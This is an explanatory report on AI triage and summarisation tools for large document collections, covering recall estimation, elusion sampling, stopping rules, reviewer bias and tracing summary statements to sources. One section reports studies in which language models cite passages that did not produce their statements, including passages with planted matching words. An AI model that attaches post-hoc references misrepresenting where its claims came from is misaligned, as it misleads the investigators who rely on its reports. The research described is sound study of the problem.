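# AI triage and summarisation of large document sets: where they help experts, and how their output should be traced and checked

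## What the tools do, and how they can go wrong

AI triage and summarisation tools sort, search and condense collections of documents that are too large for people to read in full. Lawyers use them to find the documents they must hand to the other side in a lawsuit. Systematic reviewers use them to pick relevant studies out of thousands of search results, doctors use them to condense patient records, and caseworkers and investigators use them to get through their files. The tools mainly use classifiers, which learn from human-labelled examples how to sort documents, and language models, which read and write text.

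An investigator who suspects that a construction company bribed officials to win port contracts might obtain 100,000 of the company's emails. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person about 1,700 hours, roughly a working year. This is a small case by the standards of the field. Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, had one case of about 48 million documents on its system in January 2025, as the journalist Maria Shahid reported in the *Law Gazette* in 2026.

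### From the mailbox to the decision

The software first loads the documents by unpacking attachments and compressed folders, extracting their text and building a search index. Any file missed at this stage never reaches the AI. At the end of 2025, according to Shahid, the Serious Fraud Office told defence lawyers in a bribery case concerning the company London Mining that its old review system had never processed more than 40 "container files" (zipped folders and the like), which held 600,000 items. The fault was not in an AI system. The office dropped the prosecution in February 2026. Its director of operations, Luxton (2026), wrote in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that the fault might have affected about 20 cases, though the office had seen no evidence that it had missed relevant material.

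The next step is triage. The software labels each email relevant or not relevant, or scores the emails to rank them. The investigator reads from the top and leaves the rest unread. An extraction tool then pulls facts from the emails that pass triage, such as the date, sum and payee of each payment, and enters them in a spreadsheet. A language model drafts a text from this material, such as a two-page account of how the company came to hire its local agent. Finally, a tool may flag a pattern across the whole collection, for instance that payments to the agent rose in the weeks before each contract award.

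A label, an extracted fact, a text and a claim about many documents take different amounts of work to check. To check a label, the investigator reads one email. To check an extracted fact, the investigator reads a single line or table cell, provided that the tool shows where it found the fact. A two-page text takes longer because it contains dozens of statements, each with its own source. It may also leave something out, which checking those statements will not reveal. A claim about many documents, such as a pattern of payments rising before awards, is harder still. The investigator needs the emails that fit the pattern, the months in which payments rose and no award followed, and the awards that no payment preceded.

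People still decide what to do with all this. In England and Wales the law divides that responsibility among several people, and the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) sets out their duties. Investigators must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. A disclosure officer examines the material that investigators have kept, reveals it to the prosecutor and certifies that this has been done. The prosecutor must then give the defence anything that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or assist the defence. *Computer Weekly* reports that police officers spent an estimated 532,000 hours on disclosure work in 2022/23, a workload that explains much of the interest in automating it. The independent review that prompted the Home Office's response supported using AI to analyse and sort material, on condition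 that it stay "always under human control".

### How the software arrives at a label or a summary

A trained classifier learns from documents that a reviewer has already labelled. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe the usual method in legal work. The software breaks each document into features, which may be words, phrases or fragments of words. It uses the labelled documents to estimate how well each feature separates relevant documents from the rest, then combines these estimates into a probability that each unread document is relevant. In the port case, the agent's surname might raise that probability for an email, and the word "canteen" might lower it.

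Grossman and Cormack rate continuous active learning as the most effective form of this method where people will read every document before handing it over. The reviewer starts by supplying one or more relevant documents, and may even make one up. The classifier scores the collection, the reviewer labels some of the top scorers, and the classifier trains again on the enlarged set of labels. This repeats until very few of the top-scoring documents are relevant and those few add nothing new or important. Sampling then tests whether much relevant material remains.

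A language model needs only written instructions, not labelled examples. One commercial product of this kind is aiR, from the software company Relativity. According to Relativity's product documentation page *aiR for Review*, the software sends the model one document at a time together with the review criteria, and nothing the model learns from one document carries over to the next. The output, according to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* (2026), is a score from 0 to 4, a written rationale, a counter-argument against that rationale, and up to five supporting quotations. A document that the software could not analyse, because its text was missing or too long, gets a score of −1. Scores can also change between runs on identical inputs. Relativity describes the changes as slight, typically between neighbouring levels such as 1 (not relevant) and 2 (borderline), but an investigator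 who reads everything scored 2 or higher could get a somewhat different set of documents from a second run.

The two methods also fail differently. If the company's staff called the bribes "port fees" and the investigator's criteria do not mention the phrase, the language model may overlook it in every email until someone rewrites the criteria. A classifier can pick up the phrase once the reviewer has labelled a few emails that contain it, but it cannot give a high rank to a kind of relevant document that is unlike any the reviewer has labelled.

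A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, far less than 100,000 emails, so many summarising tools first retrieve what seems relevant. The software cuts the documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It does the same with the investigator's question, then pastes the passages with the closest numbers into the model's instructions. The model writes its answer from those passages. The search can fetch irrelevant passages, or the model can misinterpret relevant ones. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, a 2025 paper on automated error analysis, includes both in its catalogue of failures. An email that the search misses has no influence on the summary.

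Tools that flag patterns may use a language model too, or they may use unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm groups similar documents without labelled examples. Grossman and Cormack noted in 2020 that vendors offered some unsupervised methods for legal review, although nobody had shown they were effective.

### Recall, precision and prevalence

Three proportions describe how well triage has gone. In this invented outcome for the port case, the software marks 4,000 emails as relevant:

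| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Set aside | 400 | 95,600 | 96,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, here 2,000 of 100,000 emails, or 2%. Recall is the share of the relevant emails that the process found, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of the emails marked relevant that are relevant, here 1,600 of 4,000, or 40%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a poor guide when prevalence is low. It is 97.2% here, but software that marked no emails as relevant would score 98%.

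Low prevalence is common. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, report a prevalence of 7.3% in one collection of documents from opioid litigation, and between 0.3% and 1.5% for the topics in a well-known test on 569,034 emails. As relevant documents get rarer, precision falls even if the software's error rates stay the same. If only 600 of the investigator's emails were relevant, the software would find 480 of them and wrongly mark about 2,430 others. Recall would still be 80%, but precision would fall from 40% to about 16%.

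Recall also falls with each stage of the work. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search, a triage tool and a team of reviewers that each catch 85% of the relevant documents reaching them. Together they catch only 61% (85% of 85% of 85%). If a supplier quotes recall for the triage tool alone, that figure leaves out the relevant documents missed at the other stages.

All these figures depend on knowing which emails are relevant. In practice, the reference standard is the labels of one expert or a panel, and competent experts disagree a good deal. According to Grossman and Cormack's summary of the research, a second team will accept no more than about 70% of the documents that an equally capable first team labelled relevant. A measured recall of 80% therefore means that the tool found 80% of the documents that a particular expert or panel would have chosen.

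### Five kinds of error, and who could notice them

Nothing in the output shows that triage has set aside a relevant email. The investigator can judge how many of the 4,000 emails in the pile are useful, which gives a fair sense of precision. But the pile gives no information about the missing 400, and people are bad at guessing how much they have missed. In an experiment that David Blair and M. E. Maron published in 1985, which Grossman and Cormack recount, lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found only 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the results could easily have seemed complete.

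An unsupported statement at least appears in the summary. *From Tokens to Semantics*, a 2026 paper on detecting such errors, treats any claim in a summary that the source text contradicts or does not support as an error. The types it lists include swapped names, wrong numbers, muddled dates and invented causes. A reader can sometimes catch one from the output alone. For example, an investigator who knows that the agent died in 2021 would question a payment to him in 2022. But the investigator could not tell an invented payment of €40,000 on a plausible date from a real one without checking the source.

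A summary gives the reader no sign of what it has omitted. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, a 2026 paper, counts a factual item, such as a date or number, as invented if it appears in the generated summary but in neither the source nor a reference summary. It counts an item as omitted if it appears in the reference summary but not in the generated one. A reader can therefore start looking for inventions from the generated summary, but looking for omissions requires another text that the reader does not have. If the two pages on the agent leave out an email in which the finance director objected to hiring him, only someone who has seen that email can know.

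Distortion is subtler, because every element of the statement has a source. The finance director writes, "I think the agent may have paid someone at the port, but I have not seen an invoice", and the summary states that the agent paid port officials. The tool has dropped a qualification and widened the claim from one person to several. *From Tokens to Semantics* has a category for each fault, and *DIAL-SUMMER*, a 2026 study of summaries of conversations, adds a related one, in which a summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. Readers have little chance of noticing these faults from the output, because the distorted sentence looks normal and is usually shorter and more definite than the original.

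The last kind of error is the wrong reference, where the statement may be true but the cited passage does not support it. *Where did you get that?*, a 2025 paper on references in summaries for analysts, sorts such mismatches by what fails to agree, for example the action, the people involved, or the time and place. It has a further class for statements containing information that the cited passage lacks. A wrong reference looks the same as a right one on the page, and may even make the statement seem more credible. It is still the easiest of the five errors to detect if the reference is a pinpoint reference, which leads to the exact passage, because the reader need only open it. Software can do part of this checking. Relativity describes an automatic check that compares each quotation with the text sent to the model and flags those it cannot find there. This will catch made-up quotations,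 but not genuine ones that fail to support the sentence beside them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Statistical theory gives the firmest answer, but only to the question of how many relevant emails triage missed. An investigator can estimate this number, whichever tool did the sorting, by reading a random sample of the emails set aside, known as an elusion sample. The estimate does not show whether any of the missed emails would have changed the case. Analysing what a reference has to do can also show, without testing any product, that a link to a 40-page attachment does not let a reader verify a sentence, though it does not show how often tools supply anything better.

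Measuring error rates requires controlled comparisons, in which researchers score tools or people against a reference standard. The results generalise poorly beyond the documents, instructions and standard used in the test, so a single error rate for AI summaries would mean very little. Cormack and Grossman, who reanalysed a comparison of two commercial tools, point out that it covered only one legal matter, one team of first-pass reviewers and one attempt at writing the instructions. In medicine, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for summarisation studies, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested their models on data from outside institutions or populations and only one analysed the risk to patients.

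How many errors reach a decision also depends on how well people check the machine's output. Experiments measure how many errors human checkers catch, but usually in a short task with nothing at stake. Trials in working organisations have real stakes and time pressure, but generally nobody involved has read all the documents, so it is easier to measure hours saved and users' opinions than what was missed.

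Case reports, such as court rulings and official inquiries, describe how a particular failure happened and often which rule followed. They do not count the times the same tool worked, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They also tend to cover errors that people can notice. An opponent who looks up a citation to a nonexistent court case will find the error, but a relevant email among 96,000 unread ones may never be found.

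## Estimating what triage has missed

To see how an elusion sample leads to an estimate of recall, take a second invented outcome for the port case, with more relevant emails than before. The software keeps 10,000 of the 100,000 emails. The investigator reads all of these, and 6,000 (60%) turn out to be relevant. The investigator then draws 1,500 emails at random from the 90,000 set aside, reads those too, and finds 6 relevant ones. The estimate follows from three formulas:

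- Elusion = relevant emails in the sample ÷ emails in the sample = 6 ÷ 1,500 = 0.4%
- Estimated number missed = elusion × emails set aside = 0.4% × 90,000 = 360
- Estimated recall = relevant emails found ÷ (relevant emails found + estimated number missed) = 6,000 ÷ 6,360 = 94%

Another random draw might have contained 3 relevant emails, or 10, so the 94% needs a range around it.

### How far off the estimate could be

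The standard exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, rules out elusion rates that would make the observed result unlikely. If the true rate were 0.87%, a sample of 1,500 would contain 6 or fewer relevant emails only 2.5% of the time, so 0.87% is the upper limit. If the true rate were 0.15%, a sample would contain 6 or more only 2.5% of the time, so 0.15% is the lower limit. Across 90,000 emails, this 95% interval corresponds to roughly 130 to 780 missed emails, which puts recall between about 88% and 98%. The calculation treats the 6,000 found as exact, which is reasonable because the investigator has read every email in the kept pile.

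A common shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. Here that would give a range of roughly 70 to 650 missed emails, which understates the worst case. If the sample contained no relevant emails, the range would have zero width. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample may well contain nothing relevant, giving the reader a misleading impression of perfect recall.

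Suppose none of the 1,500 emails is relevant. If a share *p* of the discarded pile is relevant, the chance of drawing 1,500 irrelevant emails is (1 − *p*)^1,500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%. The investigator can therefore be 95% confident that elusion is no higher than about 0.2%, which still allows for up to 180 missed emails and a recall as low as 97%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper limit after finding no relevant documents in a sample of *n* is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

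### What any audit must do

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that a cleverer check could not avoid reading the discarded documents, or manage with reading far fewer of them.

They first show that labels from the kept pile place no upper limit on how many relevant emails triage has missed. Two collections could have identical kept piles, with none of the 90,000 discarded emails relevant in one collection and all of them relevant in the other. An investigator who reads only the kept emails sees the same evidence in both cases, so any limit that holds in both must allow for 90,000 missed emails.

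The second result is a lower bound on how many documents an audit must read. Suppose triage sets aside *N* documents and the investigator wants to rule out *m* or more relevant ones among them. When triage has missed nothing, any valid audit must read on average at least (1 − *β* − *δ*) × *N* ÷ *m* of the set-aside documents, even if it uses the labels so far to choose each one. *δ* is the permitted chance of a false all-clear, and *β* is the permitted chance of failing to give a deserved one. A simple random sample that finds nothing relevant needs at most about 3 × *N* ÷ *m* documents for 95% confidence. More elaborate designs can therefore improve on it only by a modest constant factor, unless they assume something about where the missed documents are.

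The paper also covers the case where nobody has read the whole kept pile, so the number of relevant sentences found is also an estimate. In its worked example, a tool flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers label 300 of the 70,000 unflagged sentences and find none relevant, then label 500 of the flagged sentences and find 100 relevant. The simple estimate of recall is therefore 100%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the permitted 5% error equally between the two samples and calculate that at most 853 relevant sentences were missed and at least 4,983 were found, so recall is at least 85.3% with 95% confidence. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the maximum number missed to 1,287.

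These guarantees hold only if the investigator fixes the triage tool and the audit procedure before anyone looks at the audit labels, samples at random, and has labels that are all correct. The paper consists of proofs and calculated examples rather than trials on real collections, so it does not show how often reviews meet these conditions in practice.

The same reasoning applies to the search step in a summarising tool, which selects which passages the language model receives. Reviewers can sample the passages left out for a given question and check whether any contained evidence for the answer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that such an audit would not detect the other main failure, in which the search finds the right passage but the model's answer omits or contradicts it.

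### Why rare documents make samples expensive

The price of a good guarantee depends on how many relevant documents there are. In each row of this table, the investigator has read 1,500 of the 90,000 discarded emails and found nothing relevant:

| Relevant emails found in the kept pile | Most that triage could have missed | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 180 | 97% |
| 600 | 180 | 77% |
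| 60 | 180 | 25% |

To get back to 97% with only 600 relevant emails found, the investigator would have to rule out 18 or more missed emails. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's formula, the investigator would need to read about 13,800 discards without finding a relevant one, more than the 10,000 emails originally read. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review*, put the average reviewer's pace at about 300 documents a day. At that rate, one person would need a working week to read 1,500 emails and more than nine weeks to read 13,800.

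Sampling the whole collection and checking what share of the relevant documents in the sample the tool kept does not avoid the problem, because only those relevant documents count towards recall. In the opioid comparison that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed, a random sample of 1,000 documents contained 73 relevant ones, and one tool's estimated recall of 87.7% had a 95% interval from 77.9% to 94.2%. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the median in the email test mentioned earlier, a reviewer would need to read about 12,000 documents to find 73 relevant ones.

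Suppliers often describe a validation sample by its margin of error, such as "±5% at a 95% confidence level". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this means only a random sample of 385 documents, and that "±2%" means one of about 2,400. Neither percentage is a margin of error for recall. Five percentage points of 90,000 emails is 4,500, so that margin is useless for judging an elusion rate of 0.4%. The investigator should ask how many discarded documents the reviewers sampled, how many of those were relevant, and what range of recall follows.

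### Choosing and labelling the sample

The sample must be random because the investigator does not know what the tool missed. If staff called the bribes "port fees" and the tool discarded those emails, a keyword search of the discards for "bribe" or "commission" would probably miss them too. A random draw gives every discarded email the same chance of selection, including kinds nobody thought to look for.

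The investigator may still read more heavily where trouble seems likely by using a stratified sample, which divides the discards into groups, perhaps by mailbox or by year, and draws a random sample from each. The finance director's mailbox might supply 500 of the 1,500 documents read, although it holds only 2% of the discards. The overall estimate stays valid as long as the calculation weights each group by its share of the discards.

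Labelling the sample correctly is harder than drawing it. A reviewer who knows that every email in the sample was discarded, and that each one marked relevant will lower the reported recall, has a reason to be strict about what counts as relevant. In the port case, a reviewer who accepted only 2 of the 6 relevant emails would cut the estimated number missed from 360 to 120 and raise the reported recall from 94% to 98%.

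Experienced lawyers seem to have done something like this in a real case. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, describe an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company, with more than 300 million documents and practising barristers as reviewers. For each category of document, the team ran two elusion tests on a leading commercial tool, one with the reviewers who had done the main review and one with a different pair. For six categories they also ran a confusion-matrix test, in which the sample mixed documents that the tools had found with documents that reviewers had rejected or never seen. The estimates of the tool's recall differed widely:

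| Category | Confusion-matrix test | Elusion test, same reviewers | Elusion test, different reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 59% | 91% | 40% |

With the same reviewers, the elusion test gave the higher figure in five of the six categories. Using different reviewers did not fix the problem, presumably because they also knew what they were reading. In another category, which was ambiguously defined, the two elusion tests put recall at 98% and 100%. Harbison and colleagues explain that the reviewers could justify marking almost every document in the sample as not relevant.

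The table does not prove that the confusion-matrix figures are right. The team also calls that method flawed, though considerably more reliable, and two team members had developed a rival tool that was included in the same tests. Even so, gaps of 20 to 50 percentage points are far larger than the sampling errors that the intervals describe.

The remedy is to keep reviewers from knowing which documents the tool rejected. In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, which draws on the same lawsuit, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) propose two ways to build blind labelling into the review. In the port case, the investigator's team could mix the 1,500 sampled discards into the ordinary batches of emails, so that a reviewer would apply the same standard to both. Cormack and colleagues object in particular to the circular practice, common in litigation, of using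 the same reviewers' decisions to train the tool, determine when to stop and validate the result.

They also argue that a recall figure is useful only for comparing methods. Competent reviewers disagree about relevance, so even a team that read all 100,000 emails would not score 100% against someone else's labels. If the tool scores 80% against blind labels and a full manual reading scores 78%, the tool is a reasonable substitute for the manual reading. A score of 80% on its own might reflect a weak tool or a reviewer with an unusually broad idea of relevance.

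Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a partial correction for reviewers who overlook relevant documents at a known rate. If a reviewer recognises at least 70% of the relevant emails in the sample, the investigator divides the upper limit on elusion by 0.7, which raises a maximum of 180 missed emails to about 257. The correction does not adjust the number of relevant emails found, which may be too high if the reviewer was too ready to mark emails as relevant.

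### When to stop reading a ranked list

In continuous active learning, the tool ranks the documents instead of dividing them into two piles, and the reviewer works down the list and must decide where to stop. If the rule is to stop when relevant documents become scarce, the stopping point depends on who is reviewing. In one of the Irish reviews, four barristers worked in parallel on documents from the same ranking. In their thirty-ninth batches, one marked 3% of the documents as relevant and another marked 97%.

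Formal stopping rules replace this impression with a calculation. A "knee" rule stops when the rate of new relevant documents drops sharply compared with the start. Under a "target" rule, the reviewer first samples the collection at random until, say, five relevant documents turn up, then reads down the ranking until all five have appeared. Provided that the ranking made no use of those five, the chance that all of them would appear by the time the reviewer had reached only 55% of the relevant documents is about 5% (0.55 to the fifth power). *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes rules that estimate the total number of relevant documents during the review. An optimistic version stops when the best estimate puts recall at the desired level, and a conservative version uses the 95% interval instead.

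The cautious rules require a lot of reading. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, compared several stopping rules on 135 questions from medical reviews of diagnostic tests. The target rule with five documents reached an average recall of 99.9% but left only 33% of the documents unread. One version of the knee rule left 75% unread, with an average recall of 91%.

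Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's rule uses elusion samples, and its guarantee does not depend on how quickly relevant documents thin out. Applied to the port case, it goes as follows:

1. The investigator finishes training the classifier, freezes the ranking, and chooses three possible stopping points: after 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 emails.
2. The investigator sets a limit on missed emails, here 300, and a permitted error of 5%.
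3. The first test is of the most generous stopping point. A random sample of 1,500 from the 70,000 emails below rank 30,000 contains nothing relevant, so at most about 140 relevant emails lie there. This passes.
4. The next test is at 20,000. A sample of 1,500 from the 80,000 emails below that rank contains one relevant email, which gives a maximum of about 250. This passes too.
5. At 10,000, the sample from the remaining 90,000 contains 6 relevant emails, so the maximum is about 710. This fails.
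6. The investigator stops testing and reads the top 20,000, the last stopping point that passed.

If the first test had failed, the rule would have approved none of the three stopping points.

Testing the stopping points from the most generous downwards, and ending at the first failure, keeps the risk of a false pass at 5% however many points the investigator lists. An error is possible only if the test passes at the first point that really exceeds the limit, because a failure there ends the procedure. The tests may share one random sample, as long as each uses only the emails below its own stopping point. Many people would instead start at 10,000 and extend the review until a sample came back clean. Each extra attempt brings another chance of a lucky sample, and with three attempts the risk of a false pass could approach 15%.

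### When one document decides the case

Recall counts every relevant document equally. Suppose the email in which the finance director objected to hiring the agent is among the 90,000 discards. A random sample of 1,500 has a 1 in 60 chance of including it. If it is the only relevant email there, the sample will most likely contain nothing relevant, and the investigator will report recall close to 100%.

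Sampling cannot fix this with a reasonable amount of reading. To be 95% confident that no relevant email remained, the investigator would have to read 85,500 of the 90,000. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound, even an audit that failed half the time to confirm that a pile contained no relevant emails would require reading 40,500 on average.

For other tasks, low recall does little harm. Under one rule that Fletcher and Stevenson tested, reviewers ignore recall and judge whether a diagnostic test is better or worse than a fixed standard. They recalculate the test's accuracy after each relevant study and stop once the whole 95% margin of error lies on one side of the standard. For false-positive rates, reviewers following this rule would have read only 31% of the relevant studies on average and reached the same verdict as with all of them in 97% of cases. For sensitivity, the figures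 were 42% and 93%. Large studies dominate such calculations, so one more small study rarely changes the answer. Even so, stopping early would have changed 3% to 7% of the verdicts.

A second paper by the same authors, *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), covers both situations with a single rule. For a patent examiner, one earlier document that describes the invention is enough to reject the application, while for a systematic reviewer the evidence accumulates study by study. In either case the person should keep reading while

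chance that the next document bears on the decision × value of knowing the truth before deciding > cost of reading one document.

If deciding now would lose £100,000 on average compared with deciding in full knowledge, and an email costs £5 to read, it is worth reading on until the chance falls below 1 in 20,000. Fletcher and Stevenson found that rules of this kind generally produced better results than recall targets, under the costs and payoffs they assumed. Such assumptions are difficult for an investigator to make because there is no agreed monetary value for an email that would have cleared a defendant. The higher that value is set, the more of the pile it makes sense to read.

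An investigator can also use the relevant emails found in a sample to work out what the tool is missing. If all six came from scanned letters with badly recognised text, the investigator has found a systematic fault and can search for the other scanned letters directly. This may be more useful than the estimate of 360.

### When a validation lapses

An investigator who changes the tool in response to such clues can no longer use the old sample to test it. Suppose the investigator adds "port fees" to the criteria after seeing the phrase in the sampled misses. The new version will catch those emails whether or not it is better at finding others. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore allow the old labels to be used to guide the redesign, but require fresh labels to certify each redesigned tool, unless the investigator planned for repeated testing from the start.

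An elusion estimate applies only to the set of discards that was sampled. A new model or a reworded prompt invalidates the estimate, even if nobody has looked at the sample, because the software may now discard different emails. Rerunning a language model on unchanged inputs can also invalidate it, since scores may shift between runs. The investigator should save the labels from the run that the sample tested and work from those.

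New documents need their own sample. If the company hands over another 20,000 emails, the earlier estimate still holds for the original 90,000 discards but does not cover the additions, which may come from different people or use different words. The estimate also does not cover files that the software never loaded, such as those in the Serious Fraud Office's unprocessed containers, because they were neither selected nor discarded.

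## What it takes to trace a statement to its source

An elusion sample shows how well the software sorted the emails, but it does not show the investigator what evidence supports each sentence of the two-page account that a language model then drafts from them. An output is traceable if a reader can trace every statement to the exact evidence for it and can reconstruct how the software produced the text.

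References differ in how far they take the reader. They form a ladder of five rungs, each of which takes for granted the ones before it:

| What holds for the reference | What a checker can do | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It names a document | Open the file and confirm that it exists | The evidence may be anywhere in the file, or not there at all |
| It pinpoints a passage | Go straight to the sentence, table cell or timestamp | The passage may concern something else |
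| The quoted words match the file | Rule out invented or altered quotations | Genuine words may not bear out the statement |
| The passage supports the statement | Accept the statement as a fair account of that passage | The source may be mistaken, or another passage may contradict it |
| The model used the passage | Treat the reference as an explanation of where the statement came from | The source may still be mistaken or contradicted |

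Some tools give no source references. For example, the summariser that the Home Office tried out on asylum cases gave caseworkers none.

Software can secure the first three. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature for developers who build tools on the company's language model, Claude. The software splits each document into sentences, the model's answer points to some of them, and the software copies the quoted words from the file. The model cannot misquote because it never retypes a quotation. The developer Simon Willison calls this fairly robust protection against invented details. However, like Relativity's automatic check, it covers only the quotation and not the model's own sentence beside it.

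How precisely a tool can point to a passage also depends on the file. Anthropic's feature gives character positions for plain text but only page numbers for PDFs. Gemini Notebook, a Google tool that answers questions from files the user uploads, cites a very short source as a whole, according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*.

### What counts as support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define support by a test in which the checker puts "According to this passage" in front of the statement. The passage supports the statement if an ordinary reader would agree with the resulting sentence, at whatever level of confidence the task demands.

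The test can only be applied to a statement that makes sense on its own. "She knew by then" has to become "The finance director knew by 14 March 2019" before anyone can judge it. Under the definition, several passages can together support a statement, and the link can involve simple reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) support a total of 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings*, although the reader has to add them up and know that the trilogy consists of those films. Rashkin and colleagues leave the question of whether the source is reliable to other methods.

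Researchers who need to check thousands of references usually use an entailment classifier, a program that estimates whether one text implies another, instead of a human reader. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) warn that simple checks like this may work poorly on legal and medical documents, where judging whether a source supports a statement can require a close understanding of the text.

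Suppose the draft account of the port case contains this sentence: "The finance director knew by 14 March 2019 that the agent was paying port officials." Its reference links to the second paragraph of an email the sales manager sent the finance director that day, and quotes it: "The agent has taken care of the people at the port." The email exists, the link opens the right paragraph, and the quotation matches the email word for word.

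The sentence still fails the "according to" test. The email shows what the sales manager sent on 14 March, but not whether the finance director read it that day, or ever. "Taken care of" might mean bribed or taken to dinner. The passage does support a more modest sentence: "On 14 March 2019, the sales manager wrote to the finance director that the agent had 'taken care of the people at the port'."

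If the finance director replied on 2 April, "No more cash for the harbour master, please", the two emails together would be good evidence that the director knew about the payments by that date, but they would not establish that the director knew by 14 March. If the company signed the port contract on 20 March, the case against the director may depend on the 19 days between those dates.

### How a correct reference can come after the sentence

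A model may have written a sentence before reading the passage it cites, although readers naturally assume that it read the passage first. Wallat and colleagues call a reference faithful only if the model received the passage and the passage both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

Some tools fail the causal condition by design because they generate the whole answer first and then run a second search for passages that fit each sentence. Others have the model write the answer and its references together, which may produce faithful references but doesn't guarantee them. A model can produce "The capital of Germany is Berlin" from its training data and then attach whichever passage shares some words with the sentence. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The reference would be correct if the passage happened to name Berlin as the capital, but not if it only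 praised the city's nightlife.

To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer with references, on questions about Wikipedia articles. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited one passage, added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. When the phrase appeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random passage, and 57% of the time if it was one that the search had found relevant but the model had not cited before.

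In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

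This happened for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other teams had developed from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly better, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

Neither study gives a rate that would apply to other tools. They tested different models and used different counting rules. Khan and Bhuyan counted every statement, while Wallat and colleagues counted only those where the planted phrase reappeared. The choice of passage can also produce a high figure by itself. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited them somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without any planted words, it had cited them 100% of the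 time. The experiments show that a few matching words can make a model cite a passage other than the one that supports the sentence, but they don't show where the answer itself came from. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text leaves the rest of the model's process unchanged.

If a person has opened the passage and confirmed that it supports the sentence, the sentence can stand, however the model produced it. The port company's emails are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answer there, but the investigator's question can supply one. An investigator who asks "When did the finance director learn of the bribes?" has told the model that there were bribes and that the finance director learned of them. Among 100,000 emails, one will nearly always look like a suitable reference. A tool that writes the answer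 first and then searches for support may miss an email that contradicts it.

A tester can check whether a sentence in a summary depends on the passage it cites by deleting that passage and running the question again. If the same sentence comes back, either another email contains the same information or the sentence never depended on the passage. Finding out which takes more runs, so the test suits an organisation choosing a tool better than an investigator checking one summary.

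### Statements that no single passage supports

Many of the most useful sentences in a summary combine facts from several documents. "The agent passed €40,000 of his June commission to the harbour master" might rest on an invoice, a bank statement and a text message. Even if each document is genuine and correctly quoted, the connection between them may be a guess. The €40,000 that left the agent's account may not be the money mentioned in the text message. Citing all three documents does not help much, because the connection does not appear in any of them. The summary should give each fact its own reference and state the inference that connects them, so that the checker can judge it separately.

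Tracing a count to its source requires a list of the items counted. If the summary says "The agent received 14 payments in 2019", the investigator needs all 14 entries, each with a pinpoint reference, and the rule for recognising duplicates, since one payment may appear in an invoice, a ledger and an email thread. Checking the entries establishes that there were at least 14 payments, but it can't show that the list is complete. Completeness depends on which documents the software searched and how many relevant ones it missed.

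Statements that something is absent are even harder to trace. No passage can support "No director objected to hiring the agent" the way a passage supports a quotation. The evidence is the search: which mailboxes and dates it covered, what it looked for, which near misses a person examined and rejected, and what a sample of the remaining emails contained. An honest statement would be narrower, such as "A search of the seven directors' emails from 2018 and 2019 found no objection." Even this needs an estimate of what the search would have missed, and sampling can hardly ever rule out a single missed objection.

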